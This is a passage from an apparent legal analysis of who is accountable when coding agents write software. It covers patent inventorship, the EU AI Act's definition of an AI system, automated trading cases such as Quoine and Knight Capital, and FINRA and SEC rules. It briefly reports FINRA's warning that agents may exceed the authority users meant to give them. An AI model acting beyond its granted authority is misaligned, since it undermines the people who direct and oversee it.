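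Under the 2024 guidance she would probably not be the inventor. Using AI did not count against her, but she had to contribute significantly herself. Giving the agent a problem was not enough, because a general goal is not a conception. A prompt could count if she had built it to draw out a particular solution, but hers named only the result she wanted. Overseeing the agent did not necessarily make her an inventor, and neither did recognising the value of its output, particularly if any ordinary heating engineer would see its usefulness.

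The USPTO allowed that a person might qualify as an inventor by showing through a successful experiment that an AI system's output works. That exception comes from unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where people may have no definite idea of a compound until someone has made it. The exception is hard to justify for a scheduling program whose steps the person can read.

She could have improved her position by changing the method. Suppose she had added a rule that no boiler may restart within ten minutes, to protect the ignition parts, and had included that rule in a second claim. The first claim, on the agent's basic method, would still have failed because each claim needed a significant human contribution. The second might have survived if the ten-minute rule mattered enough to the invention as a whole.

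Under the 2025 guidance, an examiner would ask whether she had a specific, settled solution in mind, and knew every limitation in the claim, so that putting it into practice would take only ordinary skill. The examiner would not compare her share with the agent's. She plainly had no settled solution in mind when she typed the goal. After reading the program, she knows every step and can describe it precisely, so she now has the complete idea.

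Whether that makes her the inventor depends on how one reads "formation". If conception means having the whole invention in mind, she qualifies once she understands the output. She doesn't qualify if the idea must originate with her, because she learned it from the agent. The second reading fits the older cases better. In 2024 the USPTO cited a court decision that deriving another's invention and appreciating it is not conception, and the agency cannot overrule that decision. But its 2025 guidance doesn't mention recognition of an AI system's output, so an applicant can still choose the first reading.

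Taken literally, the 2025 test is stricter than *Pannu* in one respect. A sole inventor must conceive the complete invention, while *Pannu* required only a significant contribution to it. The engineer who added the ten-minute rule contributed only part of the second claim, and the rest came from the agent. A literal reading would therefore make her position worse, which would be strange for a policy meant to favour patents. Examiners are unlikely to apply the test that way, but a court might.

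The law firm Nixon Peabody suggests distinguishing between narrow and broad requests to an AI system, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). A researcher who gives the system genetic data from particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet set conditions has a good case for being the inventor. One who asks for every possible treatment in all cancer data would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. The heating engineer's request looks more like the broad one. The firm also noted, in November 2026, that judges had not yet ruled on the USPTO's approach. South Korea has also issued guidance on the human contribution it requires, which Son discusses in *Korean IP policy for AI-assisted output clarifies the standard of human contribution* (2026).

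### Naming someone who did not conceive the invention

If the company's lawyers take the strict view, they have no inventor to name, and rivals who learn of the scheduling method can use it. That may be reasonable if patents exist to reward human ingenuity, as the USPTO argued in 2024 when it defended the human requirement. Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure, but the Federal Circuit dismissed this as speculative. He had a point about disclosure, because Nixon Peabody now advises companies to consider trade secrecy where there is no clear human inventor. The company could then run the same boilers without publishing how the method works.

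The company could instead name the engineer anyway. She would not necessarily be lying, because she swears only to what she believes, and the USPTO has told her that the agent is a tool. Thaler's applications failed in two countries because of his own statements. A less candid applicant with the same machine could have named a human on the form and passed that stage.

Examiners are badly placed to notice when a named inventor is not the real one. They see a description, claims and an oath, but not the agent's session logs, and USPTO generally presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. Its 2024 guidance made the same presumption, but told examiners to weigh any contrary evidence and reminded them that they could demand information if they had reason to doubt an inventor's contribution. It also encouraged patent lawyers to ask clients whether and how they had used AI. The 2025 guidance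 repeats none of this advice, although it leaves the general regulations behind it in place. Even the earlier system depended on applicants' honesty, because USPTO expected that they would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship.

A competitor facing an infringement suit has much more reason to look into who the inventors were. In April 2026, in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the Federal Circuit held two cable-railing patents invalid because they left out a coinventor. Two employees of Fortress, a railing company, and two employees of its quality-control contractor had conceived the final designs, according to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026). A court can correct such an error, but only after giving everyone concerned notice and a chance to be heard, and Fortress could not find the missing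 coinventor.

Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) applies this to AI. If documents in a lawsuit show that an AI system conceived the whole of a claimed invention, the owner has no human inventor to name in place of the wrong one, and apparently no way to save the patent. Nixon Peabody warns that one AI-conceived claim could bring down an entire patent, including the claims that people conceived.

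Neither law firm is describing settled law. *Fortress* was about an omitted human, and the law does not count an AI system as an inventor, so a patent claim that the engineer conceived with an agent's help should be safe from this particular challenge. Claims that no human conceived are at risk. Buyers and investors may have to account for that risk long before any court does, and Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that they should price uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk.

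A coding agent's logs could decide such a case, because they may show who proposed each feature. Companies therefore have mixed incentives to keep provenance records, since a log would help to save an engineer's patent if it showed her specifying the method but could destroy the patent if it showed her only approving it. Digital records can help an inventor. IP Update reported that in October 2026, in *Google v. Valtrus*, the Federal Circuit upheld a decision that relied on computer metadata to support an inventor's testimony about conceiving a way to merge search results.

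### Does the rule keep someone responsible?

A defender of the human requirement could say that it ties every claim to a person. Somebody has to sign the declaration, and opponents in a lawsuit can question that person about where the idea came from. Conception also requires understanding, at least in theory. According to the USPTO, an inventor who can't describe the invention in detail can't prove that they had a complete picture of it. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* anticipates attacks on patents whose named inventors did not truly understand what they claim to have conceived. A patent would be easy to attack this way if its named inventor were an engineer who accepted the agent's schedule without working out why it saves gas.

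This is closer to oversight than anything copyright requires, but it covers only an idea at one moment. The inventor has no continuing duty to maintain the product, and may have no power to change it once the employer owns the patent. Fortress could not locate its missing inventor. A company can also use a method without a patent, so long as nobody else holds one. If the engineer's employer decides that the schedule is unpatentable, it can still run all twelve boilers on it without naming an inventor.

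## The EU AI Act: rules "defined solely by natural persons"

A company can lose a right under copyright or patent law if no human was the author. Human authorship may also exempt a company from a set of duties under the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates "AI systems", and its introductory text excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". A simple program that a person wrote is therefore ordinary software, which the Act doesn't cover. The same program might count as AI if a coding agent wrote it.

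### The definition in Article 3(1)

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements.

1. The system is machine-based, so it runs on hardware and software.
2. Its makers designed it to work with "varying levels of autonomy". A program passes if it produces an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if somebody has to type in the data.
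3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning in use. The word "may" makes this element optional.
4. It has objectives. A developer can write these into the code, or they can be implicit in the way the system behaves.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. The outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
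7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment, such as a robot arm or another piece of software.

A payroll program meets all of these except the fifth. It runs by itself, has a purpose, and produces figures that a bank's computers act on. Lawyers at Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law's *EU*, make the same complaint about autonomy, since Microsoft Word also runs without continuing help from Microsoft. Inference is therefore the main test for separating AI from classical software, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites earlier commentary concluding that nothing else in the definition separates them.

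### Recital 12 and the Commission's guidelines

The phrase "defined solely by natural persons" appears in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, one of the numbered explanations that come before the Act's articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital doesn't create rules by itself. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) describes Recital 12 as non-binding guidance.

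Recital 12 is meant to exclude "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" from the definition of an AI system, along with systems that automatically execute operations using rules defined solely by people. It uses "inference" to mean both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". Two kinds of technique for building a system make inference possible: machine learning, which learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded.

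*How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025) says the Commission first published its guidelines on 6 February 2025. The Commission formally adopted them that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, can settle what the definition means.

The guidelines divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and an element of the definition does not have to be present in both. For example, a spam filter learns from labelled emails in the building phase and sorts new emails in the use phase. The filter remains an AI system even if it stops learning once it goes on sale. According to the European Commission, the words "infers how to generate outputs" refer to the building phase, although Recital 12's wider notion of inference also covers producing outputs in the use phase.

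Four categories of software may fall outside the definition because they infer nothing, or too little:

- *Basic data processing* follows "fixed human-programmed rules", with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of the system's life. Examples are a database search for last month's customers and an ordinary spreadsheet.
- *Classical heuristics* apply predefined rules to find a good enough answer. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions without having learned from past games.
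- *Mathematical optimisation* covers systems that speed up or approximate well-established methods. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression here, and also machine learning that approximates cloud physics in a weather model or allocates bandwidth on a satellite.
- *Simple prediction* covers anything that a basic statistical rule could do as well, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

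Only the description of basic data processing mentions human programming. The chess program is outside because its rules are predefined, whoever defined them.

### Why lawyers find the examples confusing

Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, wrote that the examples in the first version of the guidelines lack "an obvious underlying logic". Its main objection concerns expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. The guidelines treat an early medical expert system as AI even though doctors supplied all its rules, but they exclude the chess program, which also worked from rules that people supplied. The blog traces the contradiction to Recital 12, which excludes human-defined rules in one sentence and includes knowledge-based systems a few sentences later.

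One possible answer is that an expert system usually has a separate engine that combines the stored rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, while a payroll program follows its steps in a fixed order. That would be a sensible place to draw the line, but it doesn't explain the chess program, which also reaches conclusions nobody wrote down.

Linklaters adds that "logic-based" is a poor test because all computer programs use logic. It also objects to the guidelines' suggestion that a method may be basic if its use has been established for many years. This makes a program's status depend on how old its method is, and today's AI techniques will also be old one day.

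The regression example has the largest practical effect. Logistic regression uses records of past cases to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a borrower's default. Data Protection Report notes that lenders commonly use it for credit scoring, and that excluding it would exempt many systems from the Act's heaviest duties. Linklaters thinks the uncertainty may not matter much, because the uses that the Act regulates most will generally require sophisticated technology that is clearly AI. That argument is less convincing for credit scoring, because a few lines of arithmetic can decide whether somebody gets a loan.

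### Two identical credit-scoring scripts

Suppose an analyst at a lender writes a 40-line script for small consumer loans. It gives 30 points for an income above €2,500 a month and 20 points for three years in the same job, subtracts 25 points for each missed payment in the past year, and refuses anyone with fewer than 40 points. At a rival lender, an employee asks a coding agent for a simple script to score loan applicants, and the agent returns the same 40 lines. The employee tests the script and starts using it. An applicant who meets the income and job criteria but missed one payment in the past year scores 25 on either script, so both lenders refuse her.

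The argument for regulating only the second script begins with the building phase, which is when, according to the guidelines, a system infers how to generate its outputs. In that phase, a machine derived the scoring algorithm from an input, the employee's prompt, which is close to the wording of Recital 12. No person at the rival lender decided that a missed payment should lower a score by 25 points, so people did not "solely" define the rules. The exclusion for basic data processing doesn't obviously help the lender either, because it requires that no reasoning or modelling took place at any stage, and a coding agent arguably does both when it designs a scoring method. A practical argument is that the analyst can presumably explain the 25 points, while the rival's employee may not know where they came from.

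The opposing argument begins with Article 3(1), which is binding and requires the system itself to infer from the input it receives. The script receives an applicant's income, employment and payment record, and only adds and subtracts. The coding agent, which is an AI system, received the prompt and produced the script. If everything an AI system produced were also an AI system, a spreadsheet formula suggested by a chatbot would be one.

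Recital 12 also supports regulation less than it first appears to, because excluding systems whose rules people alone defined does not mean including every other system. The agent's script could still be "simpler traditional software". The European Commission says to judge a system by its "specific architecture and functionality", and the two scripts are indistinguishable by that standard.

This second reading, however, can't rest only on the fact that the finished script infers nothing, because the same is true of many trained models. A machine-learning tool can use thousands of old loans to produce a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that a programmer could write out in 40 lines. The finished tree never learns again. Under the guidelines it is probably still an AI system, because it learned from data while it was being built, while an identical tree that an analyst drew by hand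 is not. On either reading, the definition depends partly on how a program was made. The two readings differ on whether the relevant history is learning from data or any design work by a machine.

The text supports the second reading somewhat better. Recital 12 describes machine learning as learning from data how to achieve an objective. The agent's underlying model learned from data how to write text and code, but the scoring system in the example was not learned from lending records. The first reading also has the strange result that the Act would cover an agent's crude points table but might not cover a much more sophisticated logistic regression that a computer fitted to past loans.

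Small changes to the facts would make the case harder. If the rival had given the agent 50,000 loan records and told it to find the cut-offs that best predicted default, the script would look much more like a trained model. The analyst's script would too if she had got her cut-offs from a machine-learning tool and typed them in herself, so who typed the code matters little in these cases.

It is also unclear how much machine help would mean that people had not "solely" defined the rules. The analyst might accept one threshold from an autocomplete suggestion, or the rival's employee might change three of the agent's numbers and approve the rest. Taken literally, "solely" would bring a huge amount of new software under the Act, because AI now writes so much of it. That objection to the first reading is weaker than it sounds, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems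 to face no regulatory requirements under the Act. The burden would fall mainly on programs with a sensitive use, such as this one.

A lender could exploit the second reading by letting an agent choose the whole lending policy, saving the result as fixed rules, and treating it as ordinary software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly address this. They count several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts, and they extend this principle to agents that work through linked actions. An agent that rewrites the scoring script every night from the latest repayments would probably count together with its script as one AI system. The principle does not clearly cover an agent that wrote the script once and never returned to it.

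### What the lender would have to do

The Act regulates certain uses as *high-risk*, including assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. The European Commission's draft gives an example very close to the scripts: a system that turns payment behaviour and income into a number to support decisions on consumer credit. But the draft also requires the program to be an AI system, and says that not every automated decision-making system is one. It refers readers to the guidelines on the definition of an AI system to decide which are.

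If the agent's script qualifies, the lender takes on several duties. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds an assessment before use and logs for later audit. In practice, the lender would have to check whether the script treats any applicants unfairly, keep a record of its scores, and appoint people who understand its limits and can overrule it. Breaches can cost up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Data Protection Report.

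The lender could not avoid these duties by having an employee confirm each refusal. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having it doesn't remove a system from that category. Systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people, as a personal credit score normally does. The type of loan can matter more than who wrote the script. The draft does not count holiday loans as an essential service, so these duties would not apply to a script used only for those loans, whether a human or a machine wrote it.

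If the script is ordinary software, the Act imposes none of these duties, even though the refused applicant has lost the same loan. The Act also would not require anyone at the first lender to learn how the analyst's script works after she leaves.

The distinction would also be awkward to enforce. An inspector could tell the two scripts apart only from a record of who or what wrote them, and the rival lender would gain by naming a human author, as a company claiming copyright would.

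None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for safety parts of regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives the reason as delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Legislators rewrote the definition of a safety component in the same amendment, but did not change the definition of an AI system.

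The boiler's cut-off routine exists to prevent injury and damage, so it serves a safety function under the amended definition. If the boiler burns gas, EU product rules already require an outside body to check it. The agent's routine would therefore probably be high-risk from August 2028 if it counted as an AI system, while the same routine written by an engineer would remain ordinary software under the existing safety rules.

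The Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that started using the agent's script in 2026 could keep using it unchanged for years without having to comply, but could lose the exemption if it let the agent keep redesigning the script.

### Guidance and court cases since 2025

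The guidelines on the definition do not discuss conventional software written by an AI system, and later publications have not addressed it either. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) offers practitioners a questionnaire for classifying their systems. It asks whether a system does more than follow fixed rules, but not who wrote those rules, so both scripts would get the same answer. The questionnaire in effect follows the second reading, but it has no legal authority.

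Commentary on coding agents has mostly looked at the agents themselves or at other laws. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. Mistral AI, a French company, takes this position on its own coding tool on its *Vibe Code* page, and accepts a duty to mark the tool's output from 2 December 2026. That duty depends on machine origin, but marking a script as AI-generated does not make it an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, for cases where an agent's code goes into such a product. Kemper, in *Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, asks whether that law can keep pace with AI-generated code.

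The EU's highest court, the CJEU, has not settled the definition either, though questions from Bulgarian judges have given it the chance. In one case, a telephone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that its automatic billing was subject to the AI Act's right to an explanation. The Sofia court referred 17 questions to the CJEU in November 2024, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025). The CJEU rejected a related request in *‘YETTEL BULGARIA’ EAD v FB* (2025) because the Bulgarian court had supplied too little information. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thought that the original billing case could not yet succeed under the AI Act.

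Another Bulgarian request concerns software that is more like the scripts. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports that the judges want to know whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data an expert has entered. A ruling could show how much a program can calculate before it counts as inferring, though it might leave open what happens when an agent wrote the calculations.

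The refused loan applicant may already be protected by EU data protection law, which restricts significant decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, whether or not the computer uses AI. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) describes a pending Austrian case in which a consumer association is challenging an online shop that automatically refused payment by instalments based on credit ratings. If the association wins, applicants refused by either script could use the ruling, because the data protection rule depends on how the lender made the decision, not on who wrote the script.

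## Automated trading: what the programmer knew and who must be registered

Programs traded on financial markets long before coding agents existed, so courts and regulators have already had to decide who is accountable for a program that trades unsupervised. Singapore's highest court looks at what the programmer knew. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokerage firms, requires the people responsible for a trading program to pass an exam. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to put automatic limits on their orders, regardless of where the code came from. Only the SEC's rule works exactly the same way when a coding agent writes the program.

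### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine also did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, using software that kept offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software, which lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported the failure was off. Over the next six days, other traders gradually used up the remaining orders.

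One of those traders was B2C2, a firm with its own market-making software. Maxime Boonen, a director, had designed almost all of it. The software based its prices on the orders already on the exchange, so it would have stopped working if there were too few. To keep it running, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

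On the night of 19 April, Quoine's system calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the normal total would have been about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms made a completed order irreversible.

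Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side only should have known, provided it behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew or should have known, but the two programs had made these contracts in the middle of the night without anyone knowing.

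Four of the five judges dealt with this by examining the programmer's state of mind, because B2C2's software could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do. It was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. The judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. It would also have counted if he or anyone else running the program had discovered the problem later, but before the trades, and left the software on to exploit it.

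The evidence favoured Boonen. He had started with a very high fallback price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. The trial judge accepted that he had legitimate reasons. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The majority concluded that he could have known of the customers' mistake in advance only by foreseeing a "perfect storm" of events. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim.

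The plea was also weak because the customers' mistake was not about a term of the contract. They had ordered Quoine's system to buy at the best available price, and it did. They were wrong to assume that the exchange would work properly. The majority thought this weakness might be enough to defeat the stricter version of the plea, so the result did not rest on the programmer's knowledge alone.

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen when he wrote the code, because nobody can know about a particular accident in advance. He asked instead what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. The answer was easy because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards,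 and took his surprise as a sign of innocence.

Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and did not believe that traders had agreed to accept whatever their programs did in such extraordinary circumstances. The majority replied that the traders had chosen a system in which nobody reviews a trade before it happens, and that a court should not add a review later. There is also a practical reason for caution, because B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court can refuse to undo a trade where this would hurt innocent buyers, and nobody had argued that it would here.

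### Whose knowledge counts if a coding agent wrote the program

The majority's test assumes that the programmer has a mind. Suppose B2C2 had told a coding agent to make sure its software never stopped quoting prices, and the agent had chosen the fallback price of 10 bitcoin. The finished program would be as deterministic as Boonen's, but it would have no human author whose knowledge a court could examine. The test would be even harder to apply to an AI agent that decides each trade for itself, since the agent may respond differently to the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own".

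A court could look instead at the operator, meaning the person who gave the agent its goal or was running the software. This option has the most support in the judgment, because the majority considered what that person learned before the trades. It would work well against an engineer who noticed that the exchange was running out of orders and left the program on to profit from it. But an engineer who had never read the code would not know about the fallback price, so the plea would fail and companies would have a reason not to read it. Singapore law treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, which helps a little, but this applies to people who shut their eyes to the obvious, and one number in thousands of lines of generated code may not be obvious.

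A court could instead ask what a reasonable firm would have known in the position of the deployer, the company that put the software to use. Singapore's courts already use this objective standard for the second version of the plea, and some legal scholars favour objective standards for AI agents generally because agents have no human intentions. But the second version also requires unconscionable conduct, which depends on what somebody actually knew. A court could go further and treat the agent's logs as the company's own knowledge. If the logs recorded that only a customer in a forced sale would pay 10 bitcoin, the company would count as having known it too. But the court examined only what people knew, so its judgment does not directly support this approach.

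The remaining answer is that nobody knew. A company could then keep profits from a program written by an AI agent, though it would have to give them up if a dishonest employee had written the same code. Two academics, Low and Mik, similarly objected after the trial that if only people's knowledge at the moment of a trade counts, anyone who trades by algorithm is immune from the plea, which "cannot be correct". The majority replied that the programmer's knowledge counts, but that reply fails when the programmer is a machine. California has closed a similar gap for claims of harm by barring companies from pleading that the AI acted alone.

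Lord Mance's test would avoid the problem because it doesn't need a programmer. A reasonable trader would see the same obvious error whether Boonen or an agent had chosen the price. The disadvantage is uncertainty. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but one 20% too high would be much harder for courts to decide, and until they did, traders would not know whether their contracts were enforceable.

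Boonen could also explain his choices in court, and the trial judge could decide whether to believe him. If somebody asked an AI model why it had picked 10 bitcoin, its explanation might not describe how it arrived at the number. The agent's session log, if the company had kept it, would probably be better evidence.

Whether a contract exists doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program. The majority relied on an English decision about software that issued insurance policies automatically, in which an insurer had to honour a policy even if it did not yet know the policy existed. Legislation takes the same approach. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the states, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, generally attributes what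 an automated system does to the party using it. In Singapore, authorship becomes important only when somebody tries to escape the contract.

### FINRA's exam for people who develop trading algorithms

FINRA tries to prevent bad trading programs by educating the people who make them. According to the law firm SRZ (2016), the SEC approved FINRA's registration rule on 7 April 2016. The rule applies to people at brokerage firms who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, and to those who supervise or direct that work from day to day. They must register as securities traders, pass the traders' exam and keep up their training.

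FINRA explained its reasons in the Federal Register (2016). It had seen illegal trading by algorithms, including wash sales, in which a trader in effect trades with itself, and orders that failed to disclose short selling. Some developers could claim they didn't need to know the securities rules, because only traders had to register. FINRA wanted at least one person at the firm to understand both the trading strategy and the code that carried it out well enough to judge whether the result was legal.

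Susquehanna, a trading company, objected that good technical controls would work better than an exam, which might drive away skilled developers. FINRA agreed that controls were critical but replied that a program can work perfectly and still break the law if nobody designed it to follow the rules. This is a good answer for human developers, but it is less clear what the exam achieves when the person who passes it no longer writes the code.

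Suppose a registered developer asks a coding agent to keep a strategy profitable overnight, and the agent changes the stock index that the strategy uses as its benchmark. FINRA gives this kind of change as an example of a significant modification, which generally means any code change that affects how the strategy works. Switching market data suppliers generally does not count. The agent can't take the registration exam, so if the rule applies at all, it has to apply to a person.

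The most natural reading is that the developer remains responsible for directing the work when an AI agent writes the code. FINRA does not require junior programmers to register if a registered lead developer supervises them, and an agent could be treated similarly. FINRA does require registration for an employee who directs an outside company in building a custom algorithm, which is much the same as telling an agent what to build.

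A firm might argue that the agent's work falls under an exemption for algorithms designed and developed solely by a third party. That argument is weak if the agent followed the firm's own instructions. A firm that buys an algorithm must still have a registered person monitor its performance, and if the firm modifies the algorithm significantly, FINRA expects a registered trader to make the changes. Read literally, this would forbid an agent to make them by itself, but a looser reading would let the trader direct the agent or approve its work.

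Coding agents could also increase the number of people who have to register. FINRA has said that employees who can significantly modify a third party's algorithm must register. A salesperson who can't program may now be able to make such a change by describing it to an agent, so a firm might have to register the salesperson or restrict access to the code. If an AI agent does the trading itself, a new sentence in its prompt could change its strategy as much as new code would. FINRA's definition of a significant modification refers to changes in code, so it is unclear whether a new prompt would count.

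FINRA has discussed AI agents several times since December 2025 without settling these questions. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's annual report covered the risks of agents for the first time and repeated that FINRA's rules are technology-neutral and that firms remain responsible when they use generative AI. FINRA describes the report as a resource to help firms strengthen their compliance programmes.

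A more detailed post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, followed on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). In it, the FINRA executive Ruppert lists software development agents and trade execution agents among the kinds that firms are beginning to explore. He warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. The post creates no new requirements and doesn't mention registering developers. In December 2026, Almazora reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) that FINRA wants firms to tighten their controls on AI in 2027.

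The registration rule covers any automated system that generates orders, but it still depends on a person being primarily responsible for each system. Because the rule covers people who direct the work, there is probably still such a person in most uses of a coding agent. Registration doesn't ensure that this person has read the code, because the exam is about securities rules and one registered developer could direct dozens of agents.

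Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of AI agents that trade for retail customers. One of their concerns was "the accountability of AI developers."

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, gives brokers the same duties regardless of who wrote the trading code. A broker that can send orders directly to an exchange must have controls designed to stop duplicate orders, orders with the wrong price or size, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review the whole system regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the system complies.

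An accident on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, showed why such controls are necessary. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight had a program that split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.

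In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace an old function, Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked.

Knight had received 212 customer orders of the relevant kind. Its system turned them into millions of orders and bought or sold more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

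People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders, and its monitoring screen didn't display the limit. Engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

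The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The agency had to show only that the firm's controls were inadequate, not who had written Power Peg or what that person had intended. It concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident, and that Knight needed an automatic way to stop orders once it exceeded its capital limits.

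The rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the accident, but having the rule was not enough to prevent it. The chief executive had signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it should have said the controls themselves complied. Nine months before the accident, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem but did not review its controls more widely.

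### How the rules would have worked in each accident

A requirement like the SEC's could have prevented most of the damage at Quoine too. Lord Mance noted that the exchange did not check whether customers could pay for the trades it made for them. It committed one customer, who had about 13.5 bitcoin, to pay about 3,000. An automatic credit limit on orders would have stopped this, regardless of who had written either program or what they knew.

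FINRA's exam probably wouldn't have prevented either accident. Knight's program would have counted as a trading algorithm because it split up orders, so its lead developer would have had to register if the rule had existed in 2012. But FINRA exempts staff who only fit an algorithm into a firm's computer systems, and Knight's technician seems to have been doing that kind of work. Knowing securities law wouldn't have helped anyone notice the missing server or Quoine's outdated password. The exam is more useful against a program that breaks the law by doing what its makers intended, which a credit limit might never catch.

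The Singapore test only allocates losses after the event. If Knight had tried to cancel its trades under the majority's approach, it would have had to show that the people who programmed the other traders' software had set out to exploit such a mistake, and it would almost certainly have failed. The test therefore gives firms a strong reason to prevent accidents in their own systems, but it does not protect a firm's customers during an accident.

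Automatic limits matter more as agents write more trading code, because they still work when nobody has read the program. But if the same agent also writes the limits, it could repeat a misunderstanding in both places. A firm could reduce that risk by having different people or a different system write and test the limits. It would also need staff who can work out what has gone wrong, because a limit only stops a faulty program, and Knight's engineers made their problem worse while trying to fix it.

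## Product liability: the new EU directive

When a faulty product injures somebody or damages their home, product liability law determines whether its maker has to pay. In the European Union this liability is strict, so the victim has to prove only a defect, some damage and a link between the two. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends strict liability to nearly all commercial software. What a victim must prove and what a maker can plead in defence do not depend on who or what wrote the code.

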